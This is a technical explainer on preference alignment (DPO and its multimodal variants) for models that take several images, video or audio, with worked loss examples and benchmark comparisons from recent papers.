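# Preference alignment for models that take several images, video or audio

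## How preference alignment works with one image, and what changes with more inputs

Preference alignment is a stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Researchers developed it for text-only language models and in 2023 began applying it to multimodal models, which also take images, video or audio. It usually follows two other stages. Pre-training on captioned images or transcribed speech connects the new kind of input to the language model, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on correct responses only. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* that most multimodal models of the time had skipped the alignment stage.

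In this literature, the preferred response is mostly the one more faithful to the input, rather than the one that better suits someone's taste or values or has a better tone. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues asked annotators to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the picture does not support, and to consider helpfulness only when the two responses tied. Some datasets also cover other preferences, such as refusing harmful requests, but most of the evidence concerns accuracy.

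Training a model to generate images or video is a different task, because the judge scores the generated image or video itself. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists motion quality, consistency over time and physical plausibility among the criteria. These don't apply to a model that describes a video, which has to describe it accurately.

### From pictures, frames and sound to tokens

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. To add a picture to this sequence, a second network called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network then converts these vectors to the size the language model expects. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the connector also merges each two-by-two block of vectors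 into one token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives a count of 784 tokens for a square picture 896 pixels wide.

From that point the language model handles picture tokens much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in the model's context like the embedding of any other token. The question is in the same sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing on everything that came before. With several pictures, the sequence contains a separate run of tokens for each, and the question has to specify the right picture in words, for example "the car in Image 2".

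Models receive video as a series of still frames, and choosing which frames to include is called frame sampling. *OmniEncoder* (2026) reports that systems such as Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni sample one or two frames per second. Qwen3-VL puts the time before each group of frames as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", so that the language model can identify when something happened.

For sound, the software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An audio encoder then turns the spectrogram into tokens. The model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) uses one token for every 160 milliseconds of audio, or 6.25 tokens a second. When a video has a soundtrack, the visual and audio tokens are interleaved. According to *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni divides the timeline into short chunks and puts each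 chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens. Some newer designs, such as *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), pass pictures and sound through one largely shared encoder, but the language model still receives a single sequence.

Qwen3.5-Omni accepts up to 256,000 tokens, which its developers say is enough for over ten hours of audio or about 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame a second. On those figures, a second of video uses roughly ninety times as many tokens as a second of audio.

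### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is two responses to the same input, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. For a picture of a kitchen with a toaster but no fridge, "a kitchen with a toaster" would be the chosen caption and "a kitchen with a fridge" the rejected one.

The fridge is a likely mistake because kitchens in text so often have one. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the text alone. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) uses this toaster-and-fridge case and also measures the effect more generally, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the next token with and without the picture. As a caption grew longer, the gap between the two narrowed and the number of invented objects rose. A narrow gap doesn't prove an error, since a model can predict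 "butter" after "peanut" without a picture.

The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a reference model: a frozen copy of the model, taken before preference training, normally after supervised fine-tuning. For a picture *m*, a question *q*, a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, the loss is

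$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)
$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities, and π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. The log-ratio *u(y)* is the logarithm of π_θ divided by π_ref. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The constant β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference, so with a large β, a small shift is enough to make the loss low. The margin is the scaled log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The logistic function σ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that a judge would favour the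 chosen response, and the negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss.

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is then about seven times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, and its negative logarithm, the loss, is about 0.47. At the start of training the two copies of the model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the margin were −0.5 instead, the loss would be 0.97. Pairs that the model orders wrongly also have a larger effect on its parameters, because the gradient's weight shrinks as the margin grows.

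The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model, which is a separate model that learns from preferences to score responses. It then trains the main model to earn high scores without drifting far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to that second problem obeys

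$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

where *r* is the reward, *x* the whole input and *Z(x)* a quantity that depends on the input alone. They also assumed, following the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, that the chance of a judge preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Both responses answer the same input, so the *Z* terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss, and nobody has to train a separate reward model.

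The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen response is less likely than it was before training.

A more serious weakness for multimodal work is that the same image appears in all four probabilities. *PEA-DPO* (2026) criticises standard DPO for treating the image only as a condition, never as the thing about which the model has a preference. If rejected responses consistently differ from chosen ones, for example in length or in the use of a favourite phrase, the model can lower its loss by learning that difference and ignoring the image. *mDPO* (2024) shows examples of a model that, after standard DPO, ignored the image and made an educated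 guess. Some later methods therefore add input pairs, which compare the same response under the true input and under an altered one.

### The single-image recipe of 2023 and 2024

The early projects differed mainly in where their pairs came from. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct the wrong segments of a response, then used the corrected version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Their 1,400 corrected responses averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections. In a human check on 146 questions, the share of responses with an error about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, though more than half the responses still contained some error. The project had also changed its earlier training data, so the corrections may not explain the whole gain. Zhou, Cui and colleagues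 (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, used no human labour. They took 17,000 existing answers as the chosen responses and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, write plausible errors into them to make the rejected ones. They also added random noise to the picture and used what the model then produced as a further rejected response. For example, with the words "a knife and" already written and the picture partly obscured, the model favoured "fork", although the photograph showed a plate.

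It was hard to tell how much each ingredient contributed. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) pointed out that each project had used its own data, and often a different base model and training method. They also found that one noise setting did not suit every picture.

DPO is no longer the default everywhere. Qwen3-VL's developers list supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning as the stages after pre-training. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers report using DPO on human-annotated pairs to train the component that produces speech, and distillation and reinforcement learning to train the component that processes the input and writes text. Other projects use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled response's reward with its group's average.

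### What changes with more inputs

With one image, most of the evidence for a response is visible. The image fits easily into the model's input sequence, an annotator can check it quickly, and enough blur removes the evidence. All of this becomes harder with more images, video or audio.

When the input contains several images, a response can accurately describe one of them and still be wrong because the question was about another. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, show a model that is asked about Image 3, which contains birds and sky, but answers from Image 4, which shows a train on its tracks. In another example, the question is about a white car in Image 2, and the model gives the colour of a motorcycle in Image 3. Single-image preference alignment produced many rejected responses that named absent objects. Training on those responses teaches a model not to invent objects,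 which is of limited use when the objects it mentions are present in a different image.

*The right moment.* With video, a model can make the same kind of mistake about when something happened. Suppose a cook chops an onion and then cracks an egg. "She cracks the egg before chopping the onion" describes two real events in the wrong order, and no single frame could reveal the mistake. *OmniHallu* (2026), a study of automatic hallucination detection, identifies event order, omitted intermediate actions and wrong causes as the main difficulties with video, especially when the evidence lies in frames far apart.

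A model given both video and sound has to use the one that answers the question. If a clip shows a man reading silently while a dog barks off screen, a model that relies on the picture may say that the man is making the noise. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 examples in which text, picture and sound conflicted, and most of them clearly favoured the picture. Speech adds a timing problem, because people often describe an action before or after it appears on screen. *SVHalluc* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model can match speech to what is visible and whether it can tell when the described event occurs.

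Qwen3.5-Omni's developers give its limit as about 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame a second, so a ten-minute recording needs fewer or smaller frames. *OmniScope* (2026) notes that many of the tokens are redundant, but discarding frames can lose brief events. For example, a warning light that flashes for a fifth of a second can fall between two frames sampled a second apart. If the chosen response mentions the flash, training on the pair rewards the model for describing something that wasn't in its input, which is close to training it to hallucinate.

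The judge, the person or model that decides which response is better, needs enough information about the input to catch errors. Even with single pictures, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so they gave it human-written captions. Relying on text is riskier with a recording, because a transcript can leave out paralinguistic cues, the things a voice conveys besides its words. If a speaker says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice, a judge with only the transcript has no reason to reject the response "the speaker is content".

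*Information left in an altered input.* Zhou and colleagues wanted enough noise to make the model fall back on its language prior, but little enough that people could still recognise the picture. With too much noise, the model began to write about pixels. The usable range of alteration is narrow for a photograph and even harder to find for a video, because neighbouring frames repeat one another. A clip of a man walking a dog still shows him walking the dog after every second frame is removed. A training pair that treats the correct description as unsupported by the shortened clip is therefore mislabelled, and DPO will train the model on it just as it would on a correctly labelled pair.

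## Choosing an objective that makes the model use the input

A model can lower the DPO loss while ignoring the input if the rejected response is implausible or differs from the chosen one in length or phrasing. For example, if a clip shows a man unlocking his front door and the two responses are "he uses a key" and "he uses a spoon", anyone could pick the right one without watching.

*PEA-DPO* shows where the shortcut enters the mathematics. The model's preference between two responses is the sum of a text part and an image part:

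$$
\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}\right]}_{\text{image part}}
$$

The text part is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one when the model has only the question, and the image part is what the picture adds to that lead. The DPO loss depends only on their sum, so training can lower the loss by increasing the text part alone. Once the model has learned a pair from its wording, that pair has little further effect on training. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that multimodal preference training overfits easy pairs, and gives harder pairs more weight. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also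 points out that the two responses in ordinary preference data often differ in wording and style rather than in anything visible in the image.

### The test without images

*mDPO* (multimodal DPO) found that DPO can ignore the picture. It compared two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, trained on the same 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, one with the images and one without. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers from zero to six, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better. Adding more pairs didn't improve ordinary DPO either.

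This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little gain for the images to explain. Other measurements support the result, though. *PEA-DPO* compared a model's internal vectors for 200 samples, made up of original images and versions with the key content removed. The two groups largely overlapped before and after DPO. Wu and colleagues measured how easily a model could predict a caption with the matching image, a contradictory image and no image. Over 1,000 examples, prediction was easiest with no image and hardest with the matching one. That model had not yet had their preference training, so the problem exists before DPO, and DPO fails to correct it.

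### A response term, an input term and an anchor

*mDPO* keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms to it. Write *h(m, y)* for the scaled log-ratio, which is β times the logarithm of π_θ(y | m, q) divided by π_ref(y | m, q). With *m* as the true input and *m′* as an altered one, the whole loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(h(m,y_w) - h(m,y_l)\big)}_{\text{response term}} \; \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(h(m,y_w) - h(m',y_w)\big)}_{\text{input term}} \; \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(h(m,y_w) - \delta\big)}_{\text{anchor}}
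$$

The gradient of the response term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both under the true input. The input term pushes the probability of the chosen response up under the true input and down under the altered one. Because the response is the same in both cases, the model can lower this term only by responding to the difference between the inputs, not by favoring certain phrasing.

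The anchor compares the chosen response with a fixed value δ instead of with another response. *mDPO* sets δ to zero, so the anchor pushes the chosen response to become more likely than it was under the reference model. The push gets stronger as the response's likelihood falls below that level and weaker as it rises above it. A strong enough gradient from the other terms can still overcome this push. None of the three terms is specific to images, and researchers have since applied them to audio.

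Take β as 0.1 and suppose that after training on a clip, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +20 and the rejected one −20. The margin is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the response loss is about 0.02, so the pair looks thoroughly learned. Now give the model an altered clip without the evidence, and suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +19.9. The input margin is 0.1 × (20 − 19.9) = 0.01 and the input loss is about 0.69, the value it had before training. Only the gap matters, so log-ratios of +1.0 with the true clip and +0.9 with the altered one would give the same input loss. Training has made the response more likely by almost the same amount whether or not the clip supports it, so the model learned the preference without the clip. (It may still use the clip to the extent that it did before, since the log-ratio measures only what training changed.)

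*mDPO* also reports what happened with each added term left out. The last column comes from a separate test of image descriptions, Object HalBench.

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Answers with a hallucination | Descriptions naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Response term only (plain DPO) | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Response term and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
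| Response term and input term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The input term alone raises the score more than the anchor alone, but the two together raise it by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. A plausible reason is that the input term is also a difference. The model can satisfy it by making the response unlikely under the altered input without making it more likely under the true one, and the anchor counteracts that.

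About half of the improvement over plain DPO came from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Scores for questions about attributes fell slightly. On a third test, AMBER, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 64.9% before training to 37.7%. The share of objects in the picture that the model mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%, so some of the gain in accuracy came from saying less. A larger model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, did not lose coverage in this way.

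### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The response term rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and lowering the rejected response's probability is usually the easier way to widen it. Halving the rejected response's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap as much as doubling the chosen response's from 0.3 to 0.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that this makes the rejected response dominate training.

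That explains why the chosen response's probability may not rise, but not why it falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traced the fall to similarity between the two responses. The model computes each response's probability from internal vectors, and if the two responses' vectors point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The paper measures similarity by summing the vectors over each response's tokens, taking the dot product of the two sums and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. Pairs with a high value contributed most to the fall.

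When training lowers the probability of a preferred response, other responses become more likely. When Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a related result by Ren and Sutherland, in which DPO concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely at each position. In a multimodal model, that token may well be the one predicted from the language prior. If so, training against one hallucination could make another more likely, though these experiments were on text.

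Further training doesn't usually reverse a fall in a chosen response's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) followed individual chosen responses over four passes through the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

Either an anchor or a supervised term that trains directly on the chosen response counteracts this. With a supervised term in the loss, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found that the chosen response's scaled log-ratio stayed between about −0.07 and +0.05 while the rejected one's fell to −14.2, but there was no run without the term for comparison. To illustrate the anchor's effect, let β be 0.1, with a log-ratio of −10 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one. The response loss is again about 0.02, but the anchor loss is 1.31, compared with 0.13 when the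 chosen response is at +20, so only the anchor penalizes the chosen response's low log-ratio.

Adding a supervised term may still be the weaker remedy. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the most similar pairs. That is awkward for multimodal work, where researchers often want two responses that differ in a single visible detail. It isn't a reason to avoid such pairs altogether, because similarity in wording did not identify the harmful pairs in their experiments. To find those pairs, a developer would have to compute the similarity measure on the model itself.

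### Choosing the altered input

How well the input term works depends on how the input is altered. After a mild alteration, the response may still be true. A crude alteration lets the model reduce the input loss without learning anything about the content, because it can learn to make every response less likely when a picture looks grey, noisy or cropped.

*mDPO* compared several ways of altering the image, with everything else fixed. Using a random picture gave a score of 2.81, close to the 2.96 of the best crop, but 40.7% of descriptions named an absent object, about the same as with no input term. A random picture is so different from the original that the model can tell them apart without checking any detail. With crops of 0–20%, the share of descriptions naming an absent object fell to 27.0%, and with crops of 20–50% it fell to 33.7%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these crop percentages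 refer to the part kept or the part removed, so the result is hard to apply to other data.

*MCM-DPO* (2025) tested altered pictures in training a model to write alt-text, the short image descriptions used by screen readers. Noise worked best at medium strength. On CIDEr, which measures word overlap with human-written descriptions, noise scored 208.0, cropping 205.2 and an entirely black picture 200.4. These differences are small, and word overlap may not reflect how much the model used the picture.

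A more selective approach removes the part of the input that matters. *PEA-DPO* makes several copies of a picture, each with a random mask of the same size, and keeps the copy least similar to the original according to CLIP, a network that represents pictures as vectors. The comparison doesn't use the question, so the method may hide the most prominent object when the question is about a small one. Some video methods do use the question to choose the altered clip.

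In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed specific objects instead. They used a detector to find and mask every instance of an object, such as the sink in a bathroom, and kept the pictures for which the model still described the object in at least five of ten attempts. They then added these pictures as altered inputs to the training data of an earlier method, SENTINEL. The share of descriptions naming an absent object fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy also fell on all four general tests, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

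Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the parts of the response that remain true after the picture is altered. Suppose the response is "a tiled bathroom with a sink and a mirror" and the alteration removes only the sink. The input term lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including the tiles and the mirror, which are still there. The model may then become less likely to give any details. Their main method avoids this by using the masked picture as the input for an ordinary response pair, with no input term. The chosen response describes the masked picture correctly, and the rejected one mentions the missing object. This method brought the share to 4.0% and did better than the input-term version on all four general tests. The two versions used different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

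*Targeted edits.* The most demanding option is to change one detail while keeping the picture realistic. Wu and colleagues assembled about 11,000 pairs of pictures that differ in an object, an attribute, a number or a position. To find pairs that models confuse, they kept those that were similar according to CLIP-style vectors but different according to a purely visual network. Each picture has its own correct response. For each response, the loss treats the matching picture as the true input and the other picture as the altered input. A model therefore gains nothing overall by rejecting pictures that look edited, because the edited picture is the right one half the time.

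Using only one direction reduced the average improvement on LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B from 8.6% to 6.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on all the correct picture–response pairs made the model 2.0% worse than before, so the benefit came from the contrast, not just the extra data.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, automated the editing. One model plans a small change that contradicts the response, an image editor makes it, and the response is then rewritten as little as possible to fit the new picture. For single pictures, they compute the preference score only over the words that describe the edited detail. Only 828 of their 19,453 edited samples changed a relation between objects, which is the nearest equivalent in a still picture to changing the order of events in a clip.

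Deng and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection to input pairs. With two different inputs, the *Z* terms in the derivation of DPO no longer cancel, leaving a term β log(Z(m,q)/Z(m′,q)) that nobody can compute. The usual input term omits it, which shifts the target by an unknown amount for each pair. They instead put both pictures in one sequence and add an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The model then compares two responses to the same combined input, so *Z* cancels again. They report that this method had the best overall results of those they compared on five benchmarks. The objection is mathematically correct, but input terms without the correction have reduced hallucination in several studies, so the missing derivation is not a reason to reject them.

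### What each term costs

For each pair, plain DPO runs the model being trained twice, once per response, and the reference model twice. The input term adds another run of each, because the model has to process the altered input from the beginning. This increases computation by roughly half, and for video most of the increase comes from processing visual tokens. The two-way loss of Wu and colleagues needs six runs of the model being trained, two of them without an image. One version of *PEA-DPO* avoids the reference runs by using the average log-probability per token instead of log-ratios. The anchor reuses a number the response term already produces, so it adds almost no computation and there is little reason to leave it out.

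Whether the input term is worth the extra run depends on the response pairs. Wu and colleagues trained two models with plain DPO and with *mDPO*, using ordinary preference data and their own pairs, in which the preference depended on a visible detail. With ordinary data, *mDPO* gave the larger average improvement on both models (2.3% against 0.8%, and 1.9% against a loss of 0.1%). With their own pairs, plain DPO improved the newer model by 4.7%, and *mDPO* did no better. On the older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain DPO gained 7.5% and *mDPO* only 1.4%. Careful response pairs can therefore provide much of the input term's benefit. A content-blind probe, a simple predictor that isn't given the input, can help a developer judge how far the pairs depend on the input.

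The input term can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at reading text in pictures fell from 58.2% to 47.3% with *mDPO*. Wu and colleagues measured a smaller fall on the same model with ordinary data, from 46.4% to 41.7%, and no fall on the newer model.

Before adding the input loss to training, a developer can check whether it is needed by measuring it on a few hundred pairs during an ordinary DPO run. If the response loss falls while the input loss stays near 0.69, either the model is learning the preference from the text or the altered inputs still contain the evidence. Looking at a sample of the altered inputs will usually show which.

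## Building pairs for questions about several images

Liu and colleagues designed MIA-DPO, the first preference method for several images, to reduce two errors: answering from the wrong image and attributing details of one image to another. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers a third error, leaving images out, and measures how quickly the errors increase with the number of images.

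They joined photographs from AMBER, the single-image test, into sets of four and eight, and asked LLaVA-OV-7B, an open model that accepts several images, to describe each one under a numbered label. Going from four images to eight raised the model's object-hallucination score from 10.2 to 50.6 and cut its coverage of the images from 74.0% to 10.3%. When the model left out a caption, the scoring program used the previous image's caption instead, so any object that appeared only in the previous image counted as invented. Missing captions therefore explain some of the rise in the hallucination score, as well as lowering coverage.

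Part of the cause may be that when the model computes a token's vector, it can draw only on earlier tokens, which it combines using weights called attention. The tokens of Image 4 can use information from Images 1 to 3, but the tokens of Image 1 contain nothing about Image 4. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Looking Back and Forth* that this one-way flow makes comparisons unreliable and leads the model to fall back on its language prior.

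The examples below use the same four photographs. Image 1 shows a tabby cat on a windowsill, Image 2 a yellow taxi outside a station, Image 3 three apples in a blue bowl, and Image 4 a man in a red coat holding two apples.

### Adding unrelated images to an existing question

MIA-DPO starts from LLaVA-665k, a large collection of questions and answers about single images. Suppose one entry shows a bowl of apples and asks "What colour is the bowl?", with the answer "Blue". The method adds unrelated pictures and rewrites the question to specify the image, as in "What colour is the bowl in Image 3?" The existing answer becomes the chosen response, so nobody has to write a new one.

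To find a rejected response, the model in training answers the question several times. For each answer, the method computes the share of image attention that went to the target:

$$
R = \frac{\text{attention to the target image}}{\text{attention to all images}}
$$

An answer becomes a rejected response if *R* is at or below a threshold. The threshold drops from 0.7 for two images to 0.6 for three and 0.5 for four or five, because attention spreads out as images are added. Liu and colleagues found that the images differed most clearly in the model's middle layers.

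Suppose the model answers "Yellow" with 35% of its image attention on the bowl and most of the rest on the taxi. The method then pairs "Blue" (chosen) with "Yellow" (rejected). If 60% of the attention had been on the bowl, the method would have discarded the wrong answer.

A last filter removes about 5% of the data by dropping answers in which the model had little confidence, pairs with very different lengths, and pairs that are nearly identical, such as "apple" and "apples". Liu and colleagues also present the pictures in three formats: as two to five separate images, as a numbered grid of up to nine, or with one picture pasted into the middle of another. Separate images train the model to find the right image by its number. The grid and the pasted picture crowd many objects into one image, where the model is more likely to mix up their details. The process produced 28,900 pairs for LLaVA-v1.5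 without human annotators or a stronger model.

### Describing every image in order

A model can answer a question about the bowl in Image 3 without looking at the cat, the taxi or the man. Li and colleagues therefore designed their method, CcDPO, to ask for a caption of every image. They had noticed that LLaVA-OV-7B scored about seven points higher on multi-image questions when it received captions along with the images. Captions with errors helped almost as much as accurate ones.

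The chosen response for the four photographs would be "For Image 1: a tabby cat on a windowsill. For Image 2: a yellow taxi outside a station. For Image 3: three apples in a blue bowl. For Image 4: a man in a red coat holding two apples." A program then creates the rejected response by damaging this one in one of three ways.

| Change | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Leave out a caption | For Image 1: a tabby cat on a windowsill. For Image 3: three apples in a blue bowl. For Image 4: a man in a red coat holding two apples. |
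| Shorten the captions | For Image 1: a cat. For Image 2: a taxi. For Image 3: some apples. For Image 4: a man. |
| Swap two captions | For Image 1: a yellow taxi outside a station. For Image 2: a tabby cat on a windowsill. For Image 3: three apples in a blue bowl. For Image 4: a man in a red coat holding two apples. |

Only swapping captions forces the model to look at the pictures. A missing caption number or a run of very short captions is obvious from the text. Across the 27,300 caption pairs, chosen responses averaged 285 tokens and rejected ones 165. Swapping captions doesn't change the length, so the missing and shortened captions must account for the difference. Without looking at the images, the model can learn from those pairs to write more and never skip a number, which is still useful if it tends to skip images.

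CcDPO's next 10,800 pairs are harder to solve from the text alone. The program draws a box or a set of points on each picture and asks for a description of the marked area. If the box in Image 4 surrounds the coat, the chosen response is "For the marked area of Image 4: a red coat" and the rejected one is "For the marked area of Image 4: two apples". The coat and the apples are both in the picture, and the two kinds of response average almost the same length (173 and 174 tokens), so the model has to check where the box is.

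The last 3,700 are input pairs. For example, the response "three apples in a blue bowl" might be paired with both the true photograph and a picture of two apples. The loss falls when the true picture makes the response more likely than no picture does, and when the contradictory picture makes it less likely. This resembles one direction of the two-way loss that Wu and colleagues used for single images.

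Training uses the captions first, then the marked areas, then the input pairs. When Li and colleagues mixed all three into one stage, LLaVA-OV scored 46.2 instead of 48.5 on MuirBench, a test with 2,600 questions about sets of images.

### Asking without naming the image

Real questions often don't say which image is relevant. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) therefore combines questions at three levels of difficulty, with 20,000 pairs for each. Level 1 questions name a single image, as in MIA-DPO. Level 2 questions name several and require a comparison or a calculation. Level 3 questions name none, so the model has to search for the relevant image.

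A level 2 question about the four photographs could be "How many apples are there in Images 3 and 4 together?" The chosen response is "Five" and the rejected one is "Six". The actual arithmetic questions use computer-generated pictures of shapes and objects, so the program already has every count. Level 2 also includes questions about family relationships between people in photographs. For these, the program takes the answer from existing labels and reverses it to get the rejected response.

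A level 3 request would be "Describe the image that contains a taxi." The chosen response is "A yellow taxi is waiting outside a station", and the rejected one might be "The images show a cat on a windowsill, a taxi, some apples and a man in a red coat". To make these pairs, Shukla and colleagues took a picture from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, describe it and name its main object. To get the rejected response, they gave the same model the whole set of images and asked it only to "caption the images".

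The pairs don't depend on the mistakes of the model being trained, so a developer can reuse them with another model. But a model trained on them might never have made the mistakes in the rejected responses. The level 3 pairs can probably also be judged often without seeing the images, because the request is for one image, the chosen response describes one scene, and the rejected response usually describes several. Shukla and colleagues also discarded the quarter of pairs whose responses were most similar, which removed the pairs that are hardest to judge from the text alone.

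### Results against untrained and supervised models

This table gives average accuracy in percent. The sets of tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model and number of tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | MIA-DPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, five tests | 40.4 | – | 43.4 | – |
| InternLM-XC2.5-7B, five tests | 53.6 | – | 57.9 | – |
| LLaVA-OV-7B, seven tests | 62.5 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 67.1 (CcDPO) |
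| Qwen2-VL-7B, seven tests | 63.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 66.6 (CcDPO) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, three tests | 43.7 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 49.0 (S2H-DPO) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three tests | 65.7 | – | 58.3 | 68.2 (S2H-DPO) |

Preference training on single images did not carry over to several. On Liu and colleagues' five tests, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 39.1 after training with LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues) and 30.7 after training with POVID (Zhou and colleagues). The POVID figure probably overstates the damage. On NLVR2, a true-or-false test about pairs of photographs, POVID scored 21.4%, when guessing would give about 50%, probably because many of its answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't parse. Its score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, also fell sharply, from 37.1% to 19.9%. On the other three tests, POVID averaged 37.5 and LLaVA-v1.5 without preference training averaged 37.7, which suggests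 that single-image training made little difference.

Some of MIA-DPO's gains also amount to only a few questions. Mantis-Eval, one of the five tests, has 217 questions, so LLaVA-v1.5's rise from 41.9% to 44.2% means five more correct answers. InternLM-XC2.5's rise from 49.3% to 60.4% means about 24 more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The supervised column shows how much of each improvement is possible without rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning improved LLaVA-OV by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for CcDPO. Shukla and colleagues improved LLaVA-v1.5 by 3.2 points when they trained on the chosen responses alone, compared with 5.3 for S2H-DPO. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses helped in both studies, but more than half of S2H-DPO's gain came from the chosen responses.

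CcDPO's most striking result is on the captioning test with eight images, where it raised LLaVA-OV's coverage from 10.3% to 83.3% and lowered the hallucination score from 50.6 to 15.3, although CcDPO's training sets contained at most five images. MIA-DPO reached 36.7% coverage and a hallucination score of 28.2. But the test requires the same kind of numbered captions that CcDPO trains on, and Li and colleagues give no result for a supervised model. Supervised training on complete lists of captions might be enough to teach a model to finish the list.

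Volume of data doesn't explain CcDPO's lead over MIA-DPO. With 28,100 pairs, slightly fewer than MIA-DPO used, it still averaged 66.5.

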